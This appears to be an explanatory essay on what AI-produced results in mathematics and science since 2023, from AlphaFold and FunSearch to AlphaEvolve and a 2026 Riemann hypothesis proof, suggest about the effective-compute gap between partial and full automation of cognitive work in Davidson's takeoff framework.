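# AI discoveries in mathematics and science since 2023 and what they show about how hard discovery is

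## Why the difficulty of discovery matters for forecasts of automation

Computer programs have occasionally produced new results in mathematics for decades. Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have done so regularly. They started by improving a few numerical bounds in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and by late 2026 they were proving some of the best-known open conjectures. Progress in the laboratory sciences has gone differently. A novel discovery is a correct result that nobody knew before. The natural comparison is with routine expert work, which consists of tasks that trained professionals regularly complete with known methods, such as reports, analyses and software changes.

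The difficulty of discovery matters for predicting when machines could take over mental work, because forecasters have to guess how much AI must improve between doing a modest share of that work and doing all of it. Original research seems the obvious candidate for the last kind of work to be automated, since few people can do it and even they fail most of the time. If it does come last, AI may have to improve a great deal between becoming useful and being able to replace everyone. If it comes earlier, either less improvement is needed or some other kind of work will take longer to automate. Research also includes research on AI, so its difficulty affects how soon AI can speed up its own development.

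### Effective compute

The usual measure in forecasts of automation is the computation used to train an AI system. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the largest training run of mid-2022 used about 3e24 of them (a 3 followed by 24 zeros). Raw counts from different years are not directly comparable, because researchers keep finding training algorithms that get more out of each operation. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, supposes that one FLOP used with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten used with 2020 software.

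A laboratory that spends $100 million on computing at 1e17 FLOP per dollar buys 1e25 FLOP. If its algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, that counts as 1e26 effective FLOP. Doubling the budget, halving the price of computing or doubling the efficiency of the algorithms would each raise the total to 2e26.

A fixed multiplier is convenient, but it assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer of Davidson's work cited measurements comparing the transformer, the neural network design that underlies modern language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The reviewer calculated that, as runs grew from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP, a fixed multiplier would understate the gain from this one improvement by a factor of about 150.

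### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

In his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson asked how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do only 20% of them. He called this the effective FLOP gap.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench does not. The report weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. A task is one that AI can "readily" perform if organisations could profitably fit AI into their work within a year of making that a priority. By this measure, 20% of tasks is a lot. Workers earn roughly half of the world's $100 trillion output, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion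 a year. Davidson conceded that the 20% mark is fairly arbitrary. He reasoned that a single success such as driving might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

His best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a factor of 10,000. In his best-guess scenario, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks takes 1e32 effective FLOP to train, and AI that can do all of them takes 1e36. He thought anything from one OOM to eight was plausible.

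Davidson converted this gap into years by dividing it by the growth rate of effective compute. At half an OOM a year, a gap of four OOMs takes eight years to cross. He then added the help that partly capable AI would give to research on chips and algorithms, which cut his best guess to five years. The median over 10,000 simulations with varied inputs was about three years. Human investment alone would cross a gap of two OOMs in two or three years. The size of the gap affected his results more than any other input except the total compute needed for full automation.

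Less intuitively, a wider gap also brings full automation sooner if the top of the scale stays at 1e36, because AI good enough to help with AI research arrives earlier. This effect depends on how difficult AI research itself is to automate. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* notes that the work seems to need deep understanding and creativity, but also that much of it is coding, which a computer can sometimes check automatically, and that benchmarks make progress fairly easy to measure. Davidson assumed that research on software and chips would be somewhat easier to automate than the economy at large.

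The two numbers 1e32 and 1e36 describe a whole economy only roughly. A fuller description would list every task with the effective compute at which AI first becomes able to do it. The spread of those values is the difficulty distribution. A later economic model, *GATE* (2025), also maps effective compute onto the tasks that AI can automate. Epoch AI, the research institute that developed GATE, assumes in *Announcing GATE* that any task becomes automatable once enough compute and innovation accumulate. If so, one can ask where discovery falls in the distribution.

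### The evidence for four orders of magnitude

Davidson first set an upper limit on the gap in effective FLOP between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. If full automation takes 1e36 effective FLOP and the largest run so far had used 3e24, the gap cannot exceed about 12 orders of magnitude. He also judged that scaling up the systems of 2022 by a factor of 300, to about 1e27, would not get them to 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine.

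Within this upper limit, Davidson looked at how quickly language models improve. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor GPT-2. Including better algorithms, the increase in effective compute was roughly 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Davidson's "extremely rough sense" was that, once AI could do 20% of language tasks, two more jumps of that size would let it do all of them. He reduced the resulting five OOMs to four because later training methods get more out of added compute. His estimate from the board game Go was smaller. About 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and DeepMind's AlphaGo system gained 300 to 700 points with each doubling of training compute. Covering that range would therefore take four to nine doublings, or between one and three OOMs, and about half as much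 starting from players good enough to earn money at the game.

The spread between tasks is more informative than progress within one. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the GPT series' scores on a set of language benchmarks and found that models would need some four or five orders of magnitude more training compute to pass 90% on the last benchmark than on the first. *Takeoff speeds report* lowers this to three to account for improved training, then raises it back to five because paid work is much more varied than language tests that researchers chose to be suitably hard for current models. The compute used for different kinds of training also hints at a wide spread. AlphaStar, a system that learned the video game StarCraft II largely by reinforcement learning (training in which a model's attempts are scored and the good ones made more likely), had about as many parameters as the first GPT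 model but took some 10,000 times the compute to train.

Evidence from brain size points the other way. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson estimated that a 10% larger brain might add 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 such steps, which would add about 110 points. He thought that increase, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155, would cross the whole gap. A model ten times larger needs perhaps 100 times the training compute, so crossing the gap would take two OOMs, or only one if training compute grows in proportion to size. Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a similar estimate of one or two OOMs. Davidson called the extrapolation heroic and said its main defect was that machine abilities don't follow a single scale of intelligence. Calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which nobody with an IQ of 45 can do in their head.

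Partial automation is awkward, which also suggests a narrower gap. Preparing a presentation means finding sources, planning, writing, checking and delivering, and software that can write slides from a neatly formatted plan saves little work if somebody must first produce the plan in that format. Davidson gave a toy example with 100 basic tasks, in which every larger job needs 90 of them and employers gain nothing until AI can do 80 of those 90. As AI learns the basic tasks one by one, almost no jobs are worth automating for a long time, and then nearly all of them become worth automating at once.

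He also considered the time span over which a system must learn to plan, which bears directly on whether research needs more than scaling.

Davidson described his guesses as "weakly informed" by the evidence and scored each line of evidence from one to five for the weight he put on it. He gave four to the spread between tasks and to the difficulty of partial automation, three to progress within one domain and to human brain size, and two to animal brains. His guess also depended on how much compute full automation would need. If it needed only 1e30 effective FLOP, he would guess a gap of two or three orders of magnitude, and if it needed 1e38 or more, five or six. The slides for a talk on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put the median at three to four.

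The reviewer thought the estimate was flawed as well as uncertain, and argued that progress within a single domain such as Go is the wrong sort of evidence. It can overstate the gap, because only the very best players make a living at the game, or understate it, because some kinds of work are much harder for AI than others. The reviewer considered the figures from benchmarks and brains more relevant, but only as lower bounds. The true gap may be far wider, and one should take the largest lower bound instead of averaging them. That objection seems right, and it raises the estimate. The reviewer still thought automation might come much faster than Davidson forecast, through some algorithmic trick that a scale of effective compute cannot represent.

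None of this evidence involves an original result, and there were few to cite in 2023. Davidson's top figure therefore includes research only by assumption, and his wording leaves it somewhat unclear how much research it includes. He defines full automation as doing virtually all cognitive tasks "as well as a human professional". Most professional mathematicians never settle a famous conjecture, so an AI might meet that standard without settling one.

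### Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec warned against judging how hard a task is to automate by how few people can do it. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he observed that the hardest things to automate were those people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. In a 1997 passage, reproduced on the web page *AI: The Great Flood*, he described human competence as a landscape with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Rising water represents the growing ability of computers.

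Davidson borrowed the picture and used the area of land to represent economic value. His reviewer wanted height to represent how hard a task is for AI compared with a competent person. A problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for generations could then lie quite low.

In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP, running for five weeks at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that Herbert Robbins had posed about sixty years earlier. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) recounts the proof and gives the machine's speed as 50 million instructions per second, far slower than a modern phone. The sixty years without a proof were evidence that the problem was hard for the people who tried it, but very little evidence of how hard it was for a machine. An open problem, meaning a stated question with no known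 published answer, may also have stayed open because hardly anyone worked on it.

### Where discovery might fall

People have traditionally expected discovery to be among the hardest tasks to automate, well beyond routine expert work. Suppose AI could handle nearly all reports, analyses and software changes at 1e33 effective FLOP but needed 1e36 to do original research. The last three orders of magnitude would then automate only a small share of the world's work, measured by wages. That share would still determine the size of the gap, because the gap extends to the hardest task regardless of its share of wages. Davidson's four orders of magnitude would look reasonable or too low. We would expect models to do office work reliably while making no progress on open problems.

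AI might instead become able to make discoveries at about the same time as it becomes able to do routine expert work. Researchers and good analysts both read, plan, calculate, notice mistakes and start again. If most demanding jobs draw on the same basic abilities, as in Davidson's toy case, AI that can do one can soon do the others. The gap would then be narrow, perhaps one or two orders of magnitude, and the first serious discoveries would be a sign that full automation of mental work was close.

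The order of automation might instead depend on how easily someone can check the work, and have little to do with how elevated the work is. The best-known case for this is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, which argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training goes best when everyone agrees what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the check tracks real quality closely and can rank answers by how good they are. A model can then make a huge number of attempts and learn from each. Davidson had listed the same property, answers that are easier to verify than to produce, among the reasons AI might do well at some tasks long before others.

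A proof that a computer can verify passes Wei's test better than a business report does, so some discovery should be automated before some ordinary office work. Other discovery should be automated late. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test. On this account, a machine's proof of a famous theorem would be little evidence about the width of the gap, because the hardest work to automate would be whatever gives slow or unreliable feedback, in laboratories and offices alike. Neither my own expectation nor Wei's rule would settle the width, though large differences in checkability between tasks make a wide gap more likely.

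Wei's supporting evidence includes few measurements of AI on tasks that are hard to check. He notes that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed, but also that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, and that one without an easy check would struggle to become popular. One way to fill this gap is to compare AI models' discoveries with their performance on ordinary professional work.

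Any such comparison has to separate three qualities that announcements tend to conflate. A result can be correct and new. It can be important, meaning that other people's work depends on it or many people have wanted it. And it can contain a new idea, one that specialists would not have reached by applying known methods more patiently. Wei cites a puzzle of the kind Google's AlphaEvolve system works on, which is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. A better packing is correct and new once a computer confirms it, but few people were waiting for it. The proof of the Robbins conjecture, found by a search through logical steps, answered a question that mathematicians had cared about for sixty years. According to Moravec, people who examined the proof reported an impression of creativity. They had little else to judge by, because a computer can check every line of a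 proof without establishing whether it contains a new idea.

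## Claims that original research needs more than scaling

Many critics of language models doubt that any amount of training compute would let these systems have new ideas. If they are right, no amount of effective compute would automate discovery. Davidson's framework instead assumes that AI that can do all cognitive tasks will come from improving and scaling up existing methods, without a new paradigm. He also considered the milder worry that scaling would work but some tasks would need far more of it than others.

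### Whether models can go beyond what they have read

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, distinguishes skill, which is what a system can already do, from intelligence, which is the ability to learn new skills efficiently in unfamiliar situations. A system can pass almost any exam without much intelligence if the exam resembles its training data. According to a summary in the transcript of his interview on *Mindscape*, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Chollet thinks language models have memorised a great many things and can interpolate between them. Interpolating means filling in what lies between known examples, as one might guess a seven-year-old's height from the heights of children aged six and eight. More training data widens the region where such guesses work but doesn't help outside it.

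In a 2025 talk summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet said that the pursuit of ever-larger models had blurred the distinction between memorised skill and general intelligence. He expected progress to come from systems that devise their own solutions to new problems, much as human programmers do.

Chollet had built a test to tell the two apart. Each puzzle in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles helps little. Language models did badly for years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, passed the first version of the test, and Chollet partly changed his view. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted in January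 2025, he wrote that passing showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", something more than pure memorised skill. He added that ARC was the simplest test of its kind he could design, and that passing it revealed little about how close a system was to human intelligence.

His later statements are harder to reconcile with that concession. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalisation. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so this leaves open what reinforcement learning might add afterwards. In March 2026 he launched ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI plays simple video games without instructions. His explanation of the results to Fast Company Middle East sounds much like his position before o3: current models are lost in these games because they rely on memorisation and retrieval,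 whereas a person would work out what to do.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, points out that a language model can give every possible next word a probability because there are only so many words. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, which contains countless details that the earlier frames don't determine. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how scientists avoid this problem by choosing a description that leaves out whatever they can't predict. LeCun thinks much of science consists of finding such descriptions. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, for example, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature and ignores the position and speed of every molecule. Similarly, treating Earth as another planet circling the Sun makes it easy to explain why some planets appear to move backwards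 across the sky.

He wants AI to learn them from observation and use them to predict the results of actions, an ability he calls a world model. A system with a world model could simulate an experiment. It could also start from a desired outcome and work out which actions would lead there, even in an unfamiliar situation. Developers of a language model, by contrast, have to train it for the situations it will face. Experts can write good answers to common questions, but there are endless unusual ones, and a system that seemed brilliant can answer those with nonsense.

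LeCun still held this view just as strongly in 2026. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he had left Meta after 12 years and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds world models. In an April lecture at Brown, he said that "AI sucks" and that people mistakenly think AI systems are smart because the systems handle language well (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He is certain that machines will one day match people in every field, including science, but he doesn't think those machines will be language models.

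The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel suggested that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Lack of knowledge, the usual explanation for failing to discover something, therefore can't explain the models' failure. As the writer Noah Carl paraphrases it, Amodei answered that he didn't know the reason but that scaling would change the situation. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) gives the full wording of Patel's question. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who posted it, had joked in 2023 that models probably had made discoveries but nobody had asked for them. By February 2025 he was less sure.

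A reader commenting on a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast divided the puzzle into whether a connection is true and whether it is useful. A computer can quickly check whether some proposed connections are true, and the reader thought reinforcement learning had largely solved that part. The reader saw no progress on judging usefulness, which may take a century to become clear, as with the algebra of the nineteenth-century mathematician Évariste Galois.

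Some mathematicians had similar doubts after AI began solving problems that Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, had left open. Metz's *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* quotes two of them from early 2026. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, compared the AI to a clever student who had memorised everything for the test without deeply understanding it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the Erdős problems, had seen no evidence that AI could generate ideas humans couldn't, which is a standard that no human mathematician meets either. He said he would be surprised to see AI do this soon.

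Tao also co-founded SAIR, a science and AI research foundation that started in early 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), SAIR's founding essay argues that more capable AI requires better scientific understanding as well as more compute.

### Answering questions and doubting them

Amodei had predicted that AI would compress a century of scientific progress into five or ten years. In March 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, replied in *The Einstein AI model* that current methods would instead produce "a country of yes-men on servers."

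Wolf begins his argument with his own career. At school he could tell where a teacher was heading and predict the exam questions. As a doctoral student he was shocked to find he was a mediocre researcher, who could invent little that wasn't already in a book and found it hard to question what he had learned. He concluded that people are wrong to think of Einstein as a very good student scaled up. Copernicus had to contradict nearly every text that an AI model of his day could have trained on. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune defence, for 25 years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Wolf thinks such shifts happen once or twice a year and account for most scientific progress.

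The hardest benchmarks of early 2025 consisted of difficult questions with definite answers that the examiners already knew. Commercial assistants also have to be helpful and compliant, so developers have little reason to train them to say that everyone is mistaken. Wolf accepted that models trained and tested this way would be strong at problems other people had posed. He expected AI soon to find at least one proof more elegant than anything by the best mathematicians, but said in advance that he wouldn't count it as a paradigm shift.

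He took the same view of "move 37", which surprised and impressed expert Go players when DeepMind's AlphaGo played it in 2016. In his view, the move was an excellent answer to a question set by the rules of Go, but matching Einstein's work would mean inventing the game. In mathematics, the equivalent might be connecting two unrelated fields and so opening a new one. Wolf repeated the Go comparison to Fortune (2025) that June.

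He thought developers might find a way to reward models for questioning what they know, whereas LeCun called for a different kind of system. He suggested keeping a recent discovery out of a model's training data to test whether the model starts asking the right questions. This test is hard to run because developers train most models on almost everything available.

### Attempts that take months

The horizon-length argument accepts that scaling works and concerns only the amount needed. It comes from the biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when people would develop transformative AI, and Davidson used it in estimating his effective FLOP gap. The horizon length is how long a model has to "think" for each data point it learns from. To a first approximation, training compute is the product of three numbers:

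training FLOP = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per data point × number of data points

When a model is trained to predict the next word, each prediction can be checked almost at once. A model learning to run research projects might have to work for a month before anyone can tell whether a project succeeded. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so lengthening the horizon (the time a model works before its result can be judged) from ten seconds to a month multiplies the training compute by about 260,000, or slightly more than five orders of magnitude, assuming the same model and the same number of data points. If training with the ten-second horizon took 1e27 FLOP, training with the one-month horizon would take about 2.6e32 FLOP.

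Davidson concluded that the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude if short-horizon training were enough for 20% of cognitive tasks but doing all of them required long-horizon training. His best guess was four, so he evidently didn't expect both conditions to hold in full.

Research seems to fit the argument well. A project can go wrong at many decisions, and its failure doesn't show which one caused it. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty in games. LeCun and Manyika discuss how the system must play to the end before it can assign credit to individual moves. But a computer can play a game of Go in seconds, so it can play millions. The argument is much weaker if a checker can score the intermediate steps of a project, or if what a model learns on short tasks carries over to long ones.

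### Experiments and tacit skill

Researchers in the laboratory sciences have to test their ideas, and testing depends partly on tacit skills, which experienced people have but can't fully write down. Examples are keeping a cell culture healthy and noticing that an instrument is malfunctioning. A model that learns from text has access only to the parts of these skills that someone has written down.

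LeCun holds a strong version of this view. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he said that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video and industrial sensor data (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He said this is why there are still no domestic robots. According to Dina, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun does expect AI to help with proteins, materials and medicine, but he points out that the models that work well for proteins are specialised.

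Derya Unutmaz, who studies cancer and chronic diseases at the Jackson Laboratory, is much more enthusiastic about language models, but he agrees that experiments are still needed. He told Metz that a model's suggestion is a proposal, not a discovery. Good proposals let him do five experiments instead of 50, but an expert still has to explain the problem to the model and pick out the interesting suggestions.

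The July 2026 essay *Brute intelligence* says that people can now get a thing done either by doing it directly or by recasting it as something like a mathematics problem, which a computer can reason through, calculate and test. It adds that many discoveries still require people to be out in the world.

### Research as a chain of ordinary steps

The opposing view is that research consists only of the steps that make up other demanding professional work, and that it is hard because so many of them have to go right.

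Simple arithmetic shows how this could answer Patel. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6% of its projects. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. A model could therefore know a great deal and reason fairly well but discover almost nothing, then begin making discoveries after a modest improvement in reliability.

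People also miss connections when they have all the necessary facts. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed natural selection. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Nature that he, like Patel, was puzzled that AI wasn't already making big discoveries, given its superhuman knowledge of mathematics and strong reasoning. But Litt thinks the sceptics are wrong about its potential. He said nobody knows what makes a human mathematician good, and it is unclear whether people have any "secret sauce" that makes them uniquely creative. In a 2024 interview with Patel, the pseudonymous writer Gwern said that intelligence is a search over many small programs, and that progress in AI comes from compute, data and trial and error. If that is right, a long enough search will produce new ideas.

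Reinforcement learning gives this view a mechanism, because a model that learns from its own scored attempts can keep methods that nobody wrote down, while a model that only imitates text has no obvious reason to surpass it. LeCun and Manyika note that a computer can run and check programs and proofs, so a system that produces them can rate itself. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) treats competition problems and research as successive stages of the same education. It likens AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad to entering an ambitious college programme, and its results on a later set of research questions to finishing graduate school.

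In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but thought that current AI could not have reached it without Alpöge's extensive guidance over several months.

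### What each claim predicts

| Claim | Expected if it is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models only recombine what they have read | Specialists recognise the main ideas in AI results from earlier work, and success drops sharply on unfamiliar kinds of problem | Specialists find a central idea with no clear precedent |
| Models don't connect the facts they know | Results that link distant fields stay rare as models learn more | Models repeatedly find links that specialists in both fields had missed |
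| Models answer questions but don't doubt accepted beliefs | AI solves problems that people pose, sometimes elegantly, but opens no new field | A model rejects an accepted assumption unprompted, or starts a line of research that others take up |
| Research attempts take too long to train on cheaply | Success falls steeply with the length of the work, and month-long projects need over five OOMs more effective compute than ten-second tasks | Models complete such projects after a much smaller increase |
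| Science depends on experiments and tacit skill | Discoveries come much sooner in mathematics and computing than in laboratories | Laboratory discoveries led by AI arrive about as fast as mathematical ones |
| Research is a chain of ordinary expert steps | General-purpose models improve at discovery and at professional work together | Models do professional work reliably but discover nothing, or make major discoveries while failing at ordinary work |

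A proof of a famous conjecture would not refute Wolf, who expected AI to produce remarkable proofs. A disproof of a conjecture that most specialists believed would be harder to judge, because the model would have contradicted accepted opinion but answered a question that people had already asked. A discovery by a model paired with an automatic checker would not contradict LeCun, who says that a system that generates many candidates and selects the best is no longer a pure language model.

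The horizon-length argument is about how much consecutive work a result requires. A thousand copies of a model working in parallel for an hour may do months of labour without any of them planning beyond that hour. The first prediction in the table is the hardest to test, because any proof can be divided finely enough to consist of familiar steps. Specialists therefore have to judge whether those steps were combined in a new way.

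## Purpose-built systems: AlphaFold, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Most of these doubts concern general-purpose models, which are language models trained for many kinds of task. The first AI systems to produce important new results were narrower. Their developers picked a problem with a clear measure of success and designed the system around it. Some of these systems predict protein structures, and others find mathematical objects by having a language model write programs.

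### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years for a single protein. They have to make enough of the protein, purify it, prepare a suitable sample and collect good data, and any of these steps can fail, as *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* explains. In 2021 the public databank of structures had entries for only 35% of human proteins, and many of those entries covered only part of the protein. Predicting the shape from the sequence alone had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

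The standard test is CASP, a biennial contest in which entrants predict the structures of proteins from their sequences, using proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered AlphaFold 2 in the fourteenth contest, in 2020. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2 typically placed the backbone to within the width of an atom. It did nearly as well, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms, on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories published after its training data ended and that had no close relative in that data. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who had helped to judge the contest, called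 the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

AlphaFold 2 relies on two kinds of evidence that biologists had spent decades collecting, rather than simulating the physics of folding, which would take too much computation for proteins of even moderate size. The first is the sequences of related proteins. Most proteins exist in slightly different versions in many species. Suppose two amino acids are far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. A program can line up many related sequences, find such pairs and infer that they touch. *Starting at Go* describes this idea as one foundation of modern structure prediction. The second kind of evidence is known structures. If a laboratory has already determined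 the shape of a related protein, that shape can serve as a template.

The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for the relation between every pair of amino acids. Its 48 blocks use each table to update the other. They also push the second table towards relations that are geometrically possible. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A second part of the network turns the tables into positions, moving and rotating each amino acid as if it weren't attached to the others. The network then takes its own output as input several times to refine it. It produces coordinates for every atom except hydrogen, with an estimate of how reliable each part of the structure is.

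Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the public databank. They then used the trained network to predict about 350,000 more, kept those it rated reliable, and trained a new network on these predictions and the databank structures.

AlphaFold 2 took relatively little computing to train. The final training run used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about eleven days, which is less than 1e22 FLOP even at the chips' full theoretical speed. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, took about 3e23 FLOP, more than 30 times as much, but wasn't reliable enough to write a business report.

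DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published more than 214 million predicted structures, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

Proteins do much of their work by attaching to other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to proteins combined with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* describes how AlphaFold 3 replaces AlphaFold 2's main blocks with a simpler module. AlphaFold 3 generates atom positions by diffusion, a method also common in image generators. It starts with the atoms in random places and removes the randomness step by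 step. The review *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction* reports that AlphaFold 3 places small molecules in their binding sites much more accurately than traditional docking programs.

By 2025 a biologist could get a plausible structure for most proteins within minutes. But many proteins work by changing shape, and AlphaFold 3 usually predicts only one of the shapes. For example, cereblon is open when nothing is attached to it and closed when something is, but Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. A chemist also can't tell from a structure alone how tightly a drug will bind. Newer systems have begun to address both problems. Microsoft's BioEmu generates a range of shapes for the same protein, and Boltz-2, which MIT and the company Recursion released in June 2025, estimates binding strength as well as structure.

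These estimates help chemists decide which molecules to make first, but somebody still has to make and test them. AI-designed drugs go through the same trials as any others, because a drug can fit its target perfectly and still be poisonous. Biologists also have to choose which proteins to study, check the parts of a prediction that the network marks as unreliable, and work out what a structure means for a disease.

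### How FunSearch works

Protein structure prediction is a single problem with millions of instances. Program search applies to many different problems, as long as a computer can score the answers. DeepMind's FunSearch was the first such system to attract wide attention. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

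1. A person writes a program that scores any proposed answer, and a second program, the skeleton, that produces answers but leaves one short function blank.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of that function, favouring those with high scores, and shows them to a language model in order of score.
3. The language model writes a further version.
4. An ordinary processor runs the new version and scores its answer. FunSearch discards programs that take too long or give invalid answers.
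5. FunSearch stores the remaining programs and picks the next pair from the store.

FunSearch divides its stored programs into several separate populations, or "islands", so that one mediocre idea can't take over all of them. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a high-scoring program on a surviving island. The language model, Google's Codey, was not trained on the problems. It wrote about a million programs, most of them useless, and about 150 processors scored them.

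The cap set problem, which Terence Tao once described as perhaps his favourite open question, is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line. Every coordinate in the grid is 0, 1 or 2, and lines may wrap around the edges. Three different points are in a line exactly when they add up to a multiple of three in every coordinate. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest set has four, for instance (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), and each of the other four points would also complete a line. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points. Nobody knew the size of the largest set in any dimension above six.

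For this problem the skeleton went through the points from highest to lowest priority and added each one to the set unless it completed a line. The score was the set's final size. The language model wrote only the function that assigned the priorities, starting from one that gave every point the same priority. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496, though only four of its 140 runs did so.

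Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest set grows with the number of dimensions. It has roughly Cⁿ points in n dimensions, and earlier work had shown that C is between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch's first attempt raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program, which a language model had written, and noticed that it treated certain groups of three coordinates symmetrically. When they restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, FunSearch could handle many more dimensions and raised the bound to 2.2202. The total increase was the largest in 20 years, and most of it depended on the symmetry the researchers had noticed.

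Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought FunSearch worked best when scoring was fast, the score reflected small improvements, and a person could isolate one part of the program to improve. They excluded theorem proving because it was unclear how to give a partly finished proof a useful score.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs the same cycle with stronger language models and fewer restrictions. It edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch rewrote a single function of at most 10 to 20 lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It uses two Gemini models, a fast one that proposes many edits and a slower one that proposes better edits. Scoring can take hours on many processors. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals. Novikov and colleagues found that it improved as the underlying models did.

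AlphaEvolve can also write programs that search for an answer, instead of programs that construct one directly. Each search program is given the best answer so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. A single slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that runs millions of trials that each take little compute. Early programs were often good at making large improvements to a poor answer, and later ones at making fine adjustments.

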